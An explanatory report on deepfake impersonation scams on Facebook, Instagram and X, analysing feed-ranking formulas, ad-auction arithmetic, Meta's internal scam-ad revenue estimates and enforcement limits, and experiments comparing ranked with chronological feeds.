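# AI Impersonation Scams on Social Platforms: What Ranking Does and What Countermeasures Achieve

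## How feeds and ad auctions decide what people see

Synthetic impersonation is the use of media made or altered with artificial intelligence to pass as a real person, brand or institution. Its best-known form is the deepfake, a video, recording or image in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did. Fraudsters use deepfakes of politicians, television presenters, doctors and business leaders to promote investments, remedies and prizes on social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and X.

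A feed ranks organic content, meaning posts that nobody paid the platform to show, while an ad auction sells the places between those posts to advertisers. Both are automated and rely on predictions of how each user will respond. A fake that draws more responses than the real bank or celebrity could therefore reach more people, though whether it does in practice has to be measured.

### From a fake video to a payment

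In 2023 a 61-year-old contract manager for a cleaning company saw a Facebook advertisement in which Elon Musk appeared to endorse an investment. According to IBTimes UK's *Grieving Son Scammed Out Of £3,250 By Ruthless AI Deepfake*, he gave his contact details and lost £3,250, part of what he had received for his late father's home. Videos for a trading platform called Quantum AI combine authentic footage of Musk with an AI-generated voice. According to *Scam alert*, a warning from the Australian government's Scamwatch, scammers also pair the videos with fake news articles, one of which shows the actor Hugh Jackman supposedly discussing his trading profits in a television interview.

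*How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes what happened to one victim between the form and the payment. Karen (a pseudonym), a former police officer from Belfast, saw a Facebook advertisement in which the politician Keir Starmer and the broadcaster Piers Morgan discussed investment bonds. Later that day she saw another in which the consumer-finance journalist Martin Lewis seemed to promote the same bonds. She took both for news and entered her contact details. Within days two "bond traders" phoned and offered to manage a cryptocurrency investment for her. They were polite and well informed, and told her the money would be tied up for about a week and she could withdraw any profit before deciding whether to invest again. She lost £2,350.

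Neither victim had to follow the scammer or search for an investment. Facebook advertisers choose an optimisation goal, which the company uses to decide who gets the ad, according to Meta's *Bidding overview* for developers. One available goal is lead generation, which means collecting contact details from likely customers. It is not known which goal these scammers chose, but lead generation would have suited them well, because they deceive people into handing over money later, by telephone.

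The unpaid route starts with the same sort of video, posted from an ordinary account or Page. Fox News' *Meta launches community notes for Facebook to replace fact-checking* describes more than 20 accounts with names based on "Kelly Clarkson Live" that used an AI-generated video of the singer. They asked viewers to comment "Christmas" to receive free money, then sent them to a WhatsApp number to claim it, a common way to harvest personal information or begin a payment scam. Fox News calls these posts ads and does not trace any victim to a payment, so that last step is an inference. The request for comments still matters because comments are among the signals that determine how widely feeds show unpaid posts.

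An unpaid post can reach strangers because Facebook adds suggestions to what people have chosen to follow. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, these suggestions come from a portion of Facebook's public content, excluding anything that breaks the company's Community Standards or Recommendation Guidelines. A fake that Meta has not yet recognised is still eligible to be suggested.

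### How a feed scores a post

Engagement ranking means ordering posts or ads by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, like, reply or share. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes four steps for ranking posts from friends, Pages and groups that a user follows. The system first gathers every candidate post. It then collects signals about each one, such as its author and format, and a lightweight model cuts the candidates to roughly 500. Further models predict what the user will do with each remaining post. Finally, the system calculates a relevance score for each post and sorts by it.

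According to Meta's longer account of Feed ranking, more than 100 prediction models feed that score. Their estimates include how likely a person is to comment, to share, and to watch a video and for how long, as well as how many more comments a post will attract if that person comments on it. Meta also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and trains predictions on the answers, and it demotes posts that its models judge problematic. One of the signals is the number of confirmed rule violations on an account, which does little against a scammer using a new account.

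Meta describes the ingredients without publishing their weights. X has published both. In August 2026 it released much of the code for its default "For You" feed, including the parameters that weight each signal, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relays from TechCrunch. The central formula, in the form that Mintlify gives in its documentation of the code, is a weighted sum:

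Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Here P(actionᵢ) is the model's estimate of the probability that this viewer will take action i. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the release, gives the weight of a like as 0.5, a reply as 5, a copied link as 20 and a report as −234. Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, so a post does not lose 234 points each time somebody reports it. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score.

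Two invented posts illustrate how the sum works. One is a bank's genuine notice about its opening hours, and the other is a fake giveaway that asks for replies. Both have the same predicted likes and copied links.

| Action | Weight | Notice: probability | Notice: points | Giveaway: probability | Giveaway: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 3% | 0.150 |
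| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.028 | | 0.133 |

The giveaway scores more than four times as high, although viewers are four times as likely to report it. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, which still leaves the giveaway at 0.100. Its lead depends on people not recognizing the scam. If the predicted chance of a report rises above about one in 1,300, the giveaway's total score turns negative, and X's code ranks it below every post with a positive score.

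Platforms can also change how they calculate the score. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, the user Mick reports new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies, which would lower the invented giveaway's score from 0.133 to −0.017. Mick could not confirm that the final setting needed to activate this rule was on. By then X had also raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and moved "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72, so any published set of weights may be out of date.

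### How an ad auction picks a winner

Each time a Facebook or Instagram user is due to see an ad, an automated auction chooses it. Meta's developer documentation explains that the company combines the advertiser's bid with the probability of the result the advertiser wants and so arrives at an "effective bid". Marketing firms that write guides for advertisers spell out the whole formula, among them Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*:

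Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for one result, such as a sign-up. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will produce that result after seeing the ad. Ad quality is based on feedback from people who view or hide the ad and on checks for low-quality attributes, according to Marin Software's *How to structure for scale on Facebook*. The ad with the highest total value wins, so an ad with a lower bid can beat one with a higher bid. Meta stresses this point, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

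Suppose an honest broker bids $40 per sign-up and the system predicts a 0.5% chance that a given viewer will sign up. The broker's ad is then worth $40 × 0.005, or $0.20, per impression (each time an ad is shown to a user). A scammer with a fake celebrity endorsement bids only $30, but the predicted chance is 1.5%, so the ad is worth $30 × 0.015, or $0.45. If the ads have equal quality scores, the fake wins. The broker would have to bid $90 to tie, while the scammer could bid as little as $13.34 and still win. At the original bids, the broker's ad could win only if it had a quality advantage worth more than $0.25 per impression. Hiding an ad can lower its quality score, but viewers who take the fake for a news clip have little reason to hide it.

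The 1.5% is the weakest part of the example. A famous face plausibly raises the sign-up rate, and a scammer can promise returns that no regulated broker may promise, but both rates here are invented. The estimates Meta's system assigns to actual impersonation ads are not public. The formula also omits the extra amount Meta charges some advertisers it suspects of fraud, a practice known from the company's internal documents.

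### Amplification needs a baseline

Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking system gives an item compared with a stated baseline. One can express it as impressions under ranking divided by impressions under the baseline. On Facebook, an obvious baseline is the "Following" view, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first, without recommended content.

If a deepfake of a bank's chief executive gets 12,000 impressions in ranked feeds and would have got 3,000 in time order, its amplification is 4. If the bank's own warning about the deepfake gets 40,000 impressions and would have got 5,000 in time order, its amplification is 8. Ranking amplified the fake, but it amplified the authentic source twice as strongly. If a researcher measured only the fake, the feed would appear to be at fault.

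A chronological feed of followed accounts is not a usable baseline for posts from strangers. It contains no posts from unknown Pages, so a fake that Facebook recommends to non-followers has a baseline of zero and the ratio is meaningless. A better comparison is a recommended post of the same age and format from an authentic source with the same follower count. Ads need a different baseline, since nobody would see them in a feed without advertising. One option is an auction decided by bids alone. In the broker example, the honest broker's $40 bid would then beat the scammer's $30 bid, which means the fake won its impression only because of the predicted response.

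### Three claims that need different evidence

People arguing about deepfakes on social platforms often conflate three claims: that ranking rewards whatever draws a response, that ranking favours fakes over authentic sources, and that platforms profit from fakes. Each can be true without the others, and without any company having intended the outcome.

Published code and company documentation largely establish that ranking rewards responses. The formulas above are built to do this, within limits set by negative weights, surveys and demotions. The remaining question is how well a predicted response reflects what people want. *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a 2026 study of X's feed, which found that the algorithm learns what users hate and shows them more of it. The reply term counts "this is a scam" under a deepfake the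 same as any other reply.

A large view count cannot show that ranking favours fakes over authentic sources, because that claim is comparative. A deepfake may reach two million views through an advertising budget, hundreds of copies posted from different accounts, paid bots or the ranking system. Good evidence would compare the amplification of paired fake and authentic posts, matched by topic, format, audience and spending. For ads, it would compare the estimated action rates that the platform assigned to impersonation ads and to the genuine ads they displaced. The nearest public result covers only authentic sources. In an experiment with 4,965 X users, the algorithm ranked traditional news outlets lower, according to Nature Asia (2026), but this does not show whether fakes moved up in their place.

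Revenue from fraudulent advertisers overstates what a platform gains from fakes, because another advertiser would have bought the same slot. If every winner in the invented auction paid its full bid, the platform would earn $0.45 from the fake and $0.20 from the broker, so the fake would add only $0.25. Refunds, enforcement, fines and users who leave reduce that gain, while an extra bidder may increase it by pushing up the prices that honest advertisers pay. Profit doesn't show that the auction favours fakes, because a company could make money from them even if its auction treated them exactly like any other ad. An unpaid deepfake might gain a great deal from ranking and bring in only the revenue from ads that appear near it.

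### Why the available figures overlap only in part

Almost no dataset counts synthetic impersonation as its own category. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, judge that the misuse of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. Researchers therefore use data on three related categories, each of which includes cases that are not synthetic impersonation and misses some that are.

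| What a figure counts | What it takes in besides synthetic impersonation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads | Fraud that imitates nobody, or imitates with ordinary photographs | Unpaid posts and private messages |
| AI-made content | Art, jokes, parody and honest advertising | Fakes that detection tools fail to flag |
| Reported impersonation | Stolen photographs, copied logos and cloned accounts made without AI | Fakes that nobody recognised or reported |

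The Austrian study *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025) found 634,041 fraudulent or problematic ads within three months. Online gambling accounted for about 71% of them, and investment fraud, the category of the Musk and Starmer videos, made up 13%. Across the schemes, the researchers saw systematic impersonation of well-known people, media brands and institutions. They report AI-generated deepfakes only "in some cases", so the total doesn't show what share of the ads used AI. The count may also be least complete where impersonation is most common. The researchers had to drop several celebrities' names from their keyword lists because text searches for those names in Meta's public ad database returned nothing, even when the team knew that such ads existed.

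## Meta's internal documents on scam ads

Researchers outside Meta can count only the scam ads they find, but Meta's staff can estimate how often the company shows such ads, what it earns from them and which advertisers it allows to continue. Reuters reviewed internal documents in which employees had recorded such estimates over about four years. It published three stories about the documents in November and December 2025, and a fourth in which a reporter bought test ads. The Pulitzer Prizes, which honoured the reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham in 2026 for their work on Meta, carry all four stories in full.

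Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the documents give a selective view that distorts the company's approach to fraud. Outsiders cannot judge how selective that view is, because they know the documents mainly through Reuters' quotations and paraphrases. Stone objected to how the figures were interpreted, but he did not call the documents forgeries.

### What Meta estimated it showed and earned

| Internal estimate | Date of document | What it counts | Meta's reply |
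|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion a day | December 2024 | Impressions of "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud | Only the general objection that the documents are selective |
| $7 billion a year | Late 2024 | Revenue from those ads | "Might be" 3% to 4% of revenue, according to a Meta manager in February 2026 |
| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion | Late 2024 | Ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods | "Rough and overly-inclusive"; the true share is lower |
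| $3.5 billion every six months | November 2024 | Scam ads of "higher legal risk", including false claims to be a brand or public figure | Disputes the document's conclusion that Meta should act only if forced |

Revenue of $7 billion a year from 15 billion impressions a day is about $1.28 per thousand impressions. Doubling the $3.5 billion also gives $7 billion a year, so the two estimates may cover the same revenue, and adding them could count it twice.

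Meta has disputed the 10.1% estimate most strongly. Stone said that it included "many" legitimate ads and that Meta had later found the true number to be lower, but he declined to provide that number. He also said Meta made the estimate to validate its planned spending on fighting fraud. According to Reuters, executives used the 10.1% figure as the starting point for their targets after a meeting with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024. They aimed for 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. If Meta kept the same broad definition, the targets also cover gambling and some honest businesses, so Meta could meet them without an equal fall in fraud.

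At a London advertising conference in early February 2026, Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said that high-risk scams "might be around 3% to 4%" of revenue, a number Meta had not validated, according to Campaign Asia's *Adland faces calls to tackle scam ads*. She explained that the 10% figure also included suspicious ads that Meta could not classify, and ads from legitimate businesses whose methods scammers copy, such as deep discounts. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) converts her range into $5 billion to $7 billion for 2024. Meta's internal estimate of $7 billion from high-risk scam ads is about 4.3% of that year's $164.5 billion revenue, just above her range. Her correction therefore removes much of the $16 billion but barely changes the estimate for high-risk scam ads.

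In March 2026 a reporter asked David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, whether the company tracks its revenue from ads it later identifies as scams. Agranovich gave no amount and called the 10% figure misleading, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

The revenue estimates leave out scams that reach users through unpaid posts, listings and messages. In a December 2024 presentation, Meta staff estimated that there were 22 billion of these scam attempts a day, more than the number of scam ad impressions. They include hoax dating profiles and scam listings posted for free on Facebook Marketplace. Reuters gives no separate count for impersonation.

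### When Meta bans an advertiser

Meta's automated systems estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. If the estimates are accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with an estimate of 90% are committing fraud, and Meta does not ban any of the ten.

A high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans. When an advertiser is 95% likely to be a fraudster, banning and not banning do equal expected harm if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). Reuters does not report that anyone at Meta reasoned this way, but the calculation shows how heavily a 95% rule favours the advertiser, unless the company has some other remedy for those just below the threshold.

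Meta also removes advertisers based on strikes, the violations it records against them. Staff wrote in 2024 that a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month.

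Some impersonators did not break Meta's rules. In April 2025, staff found $250,000 worth of fraudulent cryptocurrency ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. An employee wrote, "Current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said Meta removed the ads for other reasons. Singapore's police had sent Meta 146 examples of scams in autumn 2024, and staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies. The rest included job ads from entities posing as major technology companies. Better detection of fake faces and voices would not have helped in these cases, because staff who reviewed the material found no rule against it.

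Meta also barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from actions that could cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of 2025, according to a February 2025 document reported by Reuters. Meta's revenue for the period was $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. It included revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake as well as from fraudulent ones. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

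The cap equals less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta estimated it earned every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk. The comparison is rough, since the $3.5 billion is a 2024 figure and other teams may have removed further ads outside the cap. Elsewhere in the documents, staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion. The November 2024 document concluded that income from these ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. It also stated that leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this is company policy.

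### Penalty bids

In 2024, Meta introduced a surcharge for advertisers below the 95% threshold. Its systems estimate the likelihood of fraud before each auction, and a likely scammer has to pay more than an honest advertiser to win the same impression. Staff called these surcharges "penalty bids" and described them as a centrepiece of Meta's efforts to reduce scams.

The earlier example can show the effect. The broker's ad had an auction value of $0.20 per impression and the scammer's fake celebrity endorsement had $0.45, with equal quality scores. Suppose now that the winner pays just enough to win instead of its full bid, and that Meta subtracts the penalty from the fake ad's value. Reuters does not give Meta's formula.

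| Penalty on the fake | Value of the fake after penalty | Winner | Price the winner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.45 | Fake | $0.20 |
| $0.20 | $0.25 | Fake | $0.40 |
| $0.30 | $0.15 | Broker | $0.15 |

Without a penalty, the scammer only needs to match the broker's $0.20. With a $0.20 penalty, the scammer must cover both the broker's value and the penalty, so Meta earns $0.40 from the impression, twice as much, and the user still sees the fake ad. With a $0.30 penalty, the fake ad loses to the broker's. The broker then has to beat only $0.15, so Meta earns less than it did without a penalty.

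In this auction, Meta's income rises with the penalty up to $0.25, when the fake ad stops winning, and then drops. A company could set the penalty just below that point to maximize revenue, or well above it to protect users. Meta has not published the size of its penalties.

Stone said that tests in the months after the launch showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in overall ad revenue. If the penalties had mostly raised prices without removing ads, revenue should have risen. The slight decline suggests that they pushed out enough scam ads to outweigh the higher prices the remaining scammers paid, which supports Stone's account that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. Reuters gives no figures for either decline, and the test results don't show how many scam ads remained.

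The example also suggests that the method is weakest against scammers who make more convincing ads or raise their bids. If a better deepfake doubled the predicted sign-up rate to 3%, the same $30 bid would be worth $0.90, or $0.60 after a $0.30 penalty. Meta would need a penalty of more than $0.70 to remove the ad. A scammer could also overcome the original $0.30 penalty by raising the bid from $30 to $33.34 per sign-up. That is a small increase for a fraudster whose victims lose thousands, as the two British victims of the Musk and Starmer videos did, although most people who leave their details presumably never pay. These dollar amounts are far above real ones, since Meta's internal figures imply that a scam ad earns about a tenth of a cent per impression, but the same logic holds at lower prices if the proportions are the same.

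Meta applied the surcharge to at least one of its 200 biggest advertisers worldwide, Beijing Tengze Technology, after staff found in 2024 that more than half of the firm's ads broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the firm but did not say when. Reuters looked for the firm's headquarters and found that the listed address did not exist.

### How a click brings more scam ads

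Staff also noted in the documents that users who click on one scam ad tend to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system chooses ads based on a person's interests. In the auction formula, a click on a fake investment video raises the estimated action rate for similar ads when that person next opens the app.

Suppose that the predicted sign-up rate for fake endorsements averages 1.5% but rises to 3% for someone who has clicked on one. A penalty of $0.30 would then keep the fake endorsement from the average user but not from the one who clicked, so it would give the least protection to people who had already shown interest in the scam. These rates are invented, and Reuters doesn't report the size of the real effect.

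This is the most direct evidence in the documents that ranking increases exposure to scams, because it comes from Meta's own staff and concerns Meta's own delivery system. But it covers scam ads of every kind, not just AI impersonations, and it does not show that fakes gain more from personalisation than genuine ads do. A click on a real broker's ad should also bring more ads from brokers. Karen, the former police officer from Belfast, saw a fake endorsement from Martin Lewis hours after one from Keir Starmer. Personalisation could explain the second ad, but so could a scammer aiming several videos at the same audience.

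### Chinese agencies and the delay before review

China blocks Facebook and Instagram for its citizens but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to foreigners. These advertisers brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, over a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of that money, or more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Staff believed that roughly a quarter of all such ads on Meta's platforms came from China.

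Meta sells most of this advertising through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of about 10%. The agencies share their accounts with smaller resellers, who find the advertisers, so Meta may not know whose ad it is running. In 2024 Meta hired the London consultancy Propellerfish to study the problem. Propellerfish concluded that buying an account was "trivially easy" and that Meta's behaviour and policies encouraged the abuse.

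The top agencies also have a protection that Meta calls "mistake prevention". Meta often shuts down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as an automated system flags it, but a flagged ad from a protected account stays active until a human has reviewed it. According to Reuters, this review can take days or never happen. The delay gave scammers enough time to achieve their aims by "gaining massive impressions", in the words of one document.

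The protection has a legitimate purpose, since automated systems make mistakes and large agencies bring in many honest clients. It fails against fraud because a scam ad needs only a short run to collect victims' contact details, and the scammers still have those details if a reviewer removes the ad after three days.

In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut banned ads' share of Meta's Chinese revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, which a document described as a follow-up from Zuckerberg, and disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband, but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. The fall and rebound suggest that Meta's own effort had a large effect on the volume of banned ads. However, Meta also began admitting new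 Chinese agencies again for a time, and half of the $240 million in annualised advertising that newly verified resellers brought in broke its safety rules.

In May 2025 staff examined 800 advertising accounts that had generated $28 million in violating ads in one month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled them, and a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing a small group of accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, but said the advertisers would probably return through other accounts. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts. He added that its systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before users saw them.

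### The reporter's test ads

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz tested the system by setting up a simple website and Facebook pages for an invented cryptocurrency business. In his ads, he asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He gave his real name to three resellers, based in Vietnam, Hong Kong and Estonia, and told them he did not intend to follow Meta's rules. All three accepted him, and each charged $30 or less to set up an account, plus a commission slightly above the usual rate.

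The ads began to run within 20 minutes of submission. Over a week they reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen wrote to Horwitz, including a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. He told them all that he was a reporter and that the returns were too good to be true. He had confirmed in an earlier test that Meta often shuts down flagged ads immediately when the advertiser has no protected account. Meta's system did not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, where advertisers must verify their identity.

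Before Horwitz published the ads, a Meta feature called Advantage+ used AI to generate 10 variants with new text and new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One variant included the question "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Horwitz had written his ads as questions on legal advice, and Meta's tool turned them into claims. Meta suggested that he approve all 10 so that its system could test them on users and direct his money to those that performed best, but he declined.

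One reporter ran the test with a handful of ads and a budget of about $300, so it cannot show how often such ads get through. It does show that an openly non-compliant advertiser could use the protected accounts, and that Meta's AI could make a get-rich-quick offer more persuasive before anybody at the company had objected to it. As far as Horwitz reported, the people in the variants were invented and resembled no celebrity or official, so the experiment does not show whether Advantage+ would produce a deepfake of a real person or whether Meta would have approved an ad containing one. Rhode Island has since sued Meta, alleging that it helped create scam ads and profited from them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*.

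### What user reports can measure

In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports each week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Staff hoped to reduce that share to no more than 75%. These figures cover private messages, so the 96% does not describe how Meta handled reports of ads.

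In an October 2024 case, someone hacked the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter, posted a fake employment badge with her face on it and began promoting cryptocurrency in her name. She reported the account repeatedly, asked her friends to do the same, and estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. After about a month, a former colleague, Mike Lavery, told her that he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment. The fraudster used a stolen account and a doctored picture, both of which are possible without AI.

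Against this record, Meta cites a fall in user reports of scam ads. Stone told Reuters in November 2025 that they had dropped by 58% worldwide in 18 months. A month later, Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) put the decline at more than 50% over 15 months. Meta gave these percentages without the number of reports. The decline may well reflect fewer scam ads, and the halving of banned Chinese ads in late 2024 fits that explanation. But reports would also fall if users had concluded that reporting was pointless, or if scam ads had become harder to recognise, for example because of convincing deepfakes.

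The numbers Meta released in 2026 have the same weakness. According to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), the company took down over 159 million scam ads during 2025 and caught 92% of these before any user had complained. This total counts ads, while the internal estimate of 15 billion a day counts impressions, so the two figures can't be combined to calculate the share of scam ads Meta catches. The 92% can also include ads that people saw, since Meta could show a deepfake for weeks to viewers who all believed it and still count it as removed before anyone reported it.

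Meta already publishes prevalence, a more useful measure, for other kinds of content. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. For scams, Meta gives the number of removed ads and says later reports will contain more comprehensive data. Regular prevalence figures for scam ads would let outsiders check whether the daily total has fallen from 15 billion impressions.

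### Where AI appears in the documents

None of the estimates that Reuters published separates AI-made ads from others. The 15 billion impressions include ads for fraudulent online shops and bogus health products as well as fake celebrity videos, all of which can be made with or without AI. The closest category is the $3.5 billion from scam ads of higher legal risk, which includes false claims to represent a brand or public figure. But it also includes ads with other signs of deceit, and many impersonators use ordinary photographs and logos. The figure is therefore at most a rough ceiling on what Meta earned from synthetic impersonation that it had recognised as suspicious, and it excludes revenue from fakes that its systems missed.

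The mentions of AI include no figures. Japanese regulators objected in 2024 to a flood of scam ads that included AI-made celebrity endorsements, and Meta responded partly by cleaning up the search results in its public ad database. Propellerfish found that some advertisers in China use AI to forge identity documents in case Meta asks for them. These forgeries could weaken the identity checks that Meta is now extending to more advertisers.

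In 2025, scammers used AI-generated videos of the investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen in Instagram ads that drew retail investors into fraudulent WhatsApp groups, according to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025). Rob Leathern, Meta's former head of business integrity operations, told Lazarus that generative AI makes it far easier to create something plausible.

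Meta may also have given impersonation more attention than other fraud. In 2022 the company told staff to focus on scammers who posed as celebrities and major brands, because they upset advertisers and public figures and so threatened revenue. If that priority lasted, synthetic impersonation could make up a smaller share of the 15 billion impressions than news coverage suggests. The effort seems to have continued. In December 2025 Meta said that facial recognition had more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads it caught in testing, but it did not say how many it had caught before.

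## Experiments that switch engagement ranking off

Meta's staff could see in their own data that clicking on one scam ad leads to more scam ads. Outside researchers lack such data for ads, but they can test how platforms rank unpaid posts. They either record a ranked and a time-ordered feed for the same person or randomly assign people to one of the two, then compare the feeds to see what ranking adds and removes.

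In these experiments, researchers measured angry posts, posts from untrustworthy sources and posts from news organisations, but did not count deepfakes, scams or AI-made posts. How far their results apply to AI impersonation therefore depends on how closely a fake resembles one of the measured categories.

### Twitter's ranked feed in 2023

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) through an online work platform in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets and asked the person to rate every tweet.

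Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the time-ordered feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the time-ordered tweets and more hostile than about 59%. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Participants also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. The language model GPT-4 also rated the text of the same tweets, and the results were similar.

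Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, participants rated tweets from the ranked feed very slightly higher (0.06), but among political tweets they rated those from the time-ordered feed higher (0.18). The researchers then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common.

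Ranking by stated preference can reduce content that people recognise as unpleasant. It would probably do little against a convincing impersonation, because a viewer who believes Martin Lewis is recommending a bond may well want more posts like it. Facebook's "worth your time" surveys have the same weakness.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers looked at only one moment in each person's feed and collected no ads. The time-ordered feeds also included posts from strangers. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which covers the same month, found that participants followed about 7,400 of the accounts in these feeds and did not follow another 4,800, whose tweets had arrived as retweets. A fake from an unknown account can therefore reach a time-ordered feed as soon as somebody the user follows reshares it. *Moving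 towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that the person resharing may have found the post through the algorithm. A time-ordered feed is thus partly shaped by the ranking of other people's feeds, and comparisons with it may understate amplification.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In the largest of these experiments, a time-ordered feed contained more misinformation than the default ranked feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election campaign and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton University (2023). For three months, the researchers showed a random group the newest posts first and left the others on the default feed. The project team published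 the main changes in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

| Type of content | Facebook: average share of feed | Facebook: change in time order | Instagram: average share of feed | Instagram: change in time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
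| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the time-ordered feed raised the share of untrustworthy content by 68.8%, to about 4.4% of the feed. Participants with this feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the ranked feed (37% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more). If the number of posts they saw fell in the same proportion, they still saw about a third more untrustworthy posts a day (0.79 × 1.688 = 1.33). Their political attitudes did not change measurably.

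Part of the explanation is that Meta's algorithm, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, also pushed down sources that repeatedly shared misinformation. The time-ordered feed therefore removed these penalties along with the predictions of engagement. The 43% fall in uncivil posts suggests that the predictions on their own did favour some bad content. For untrustworthy sources, the penalties seem to have outweighed that effect.

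Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the default feed was atypical during the experiment. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes in that period to limit voter-fraud misinformation, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. In separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

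By a rough calculation, the emergency changes account for some of the difference between the feeds but probably not all of it. If the ranked feed's 2.6% was 24% below its normal level, the normal level was about 3.4%, and the time-ordered feed's 4.4% would be about 28% higher rather than 68.8% higher. The real correction may be smaller, because the experiment started on 24 September and the drop began only on 3 November. The two teams also used different definitions. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a user with two or more reports.

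In another experiment from the same project, researchers left Facebook's ranking on but removed all reshared posts. Untrustworthy content fell by 30.6%, but political news fell by more than half and participants knew less about the news afterwards. Content from trustworthy sources also fell, because it was even more common among reshares. Removing reshares would probably limit the spread of a bank's warning about a deepfake as well as the deepfake itself.

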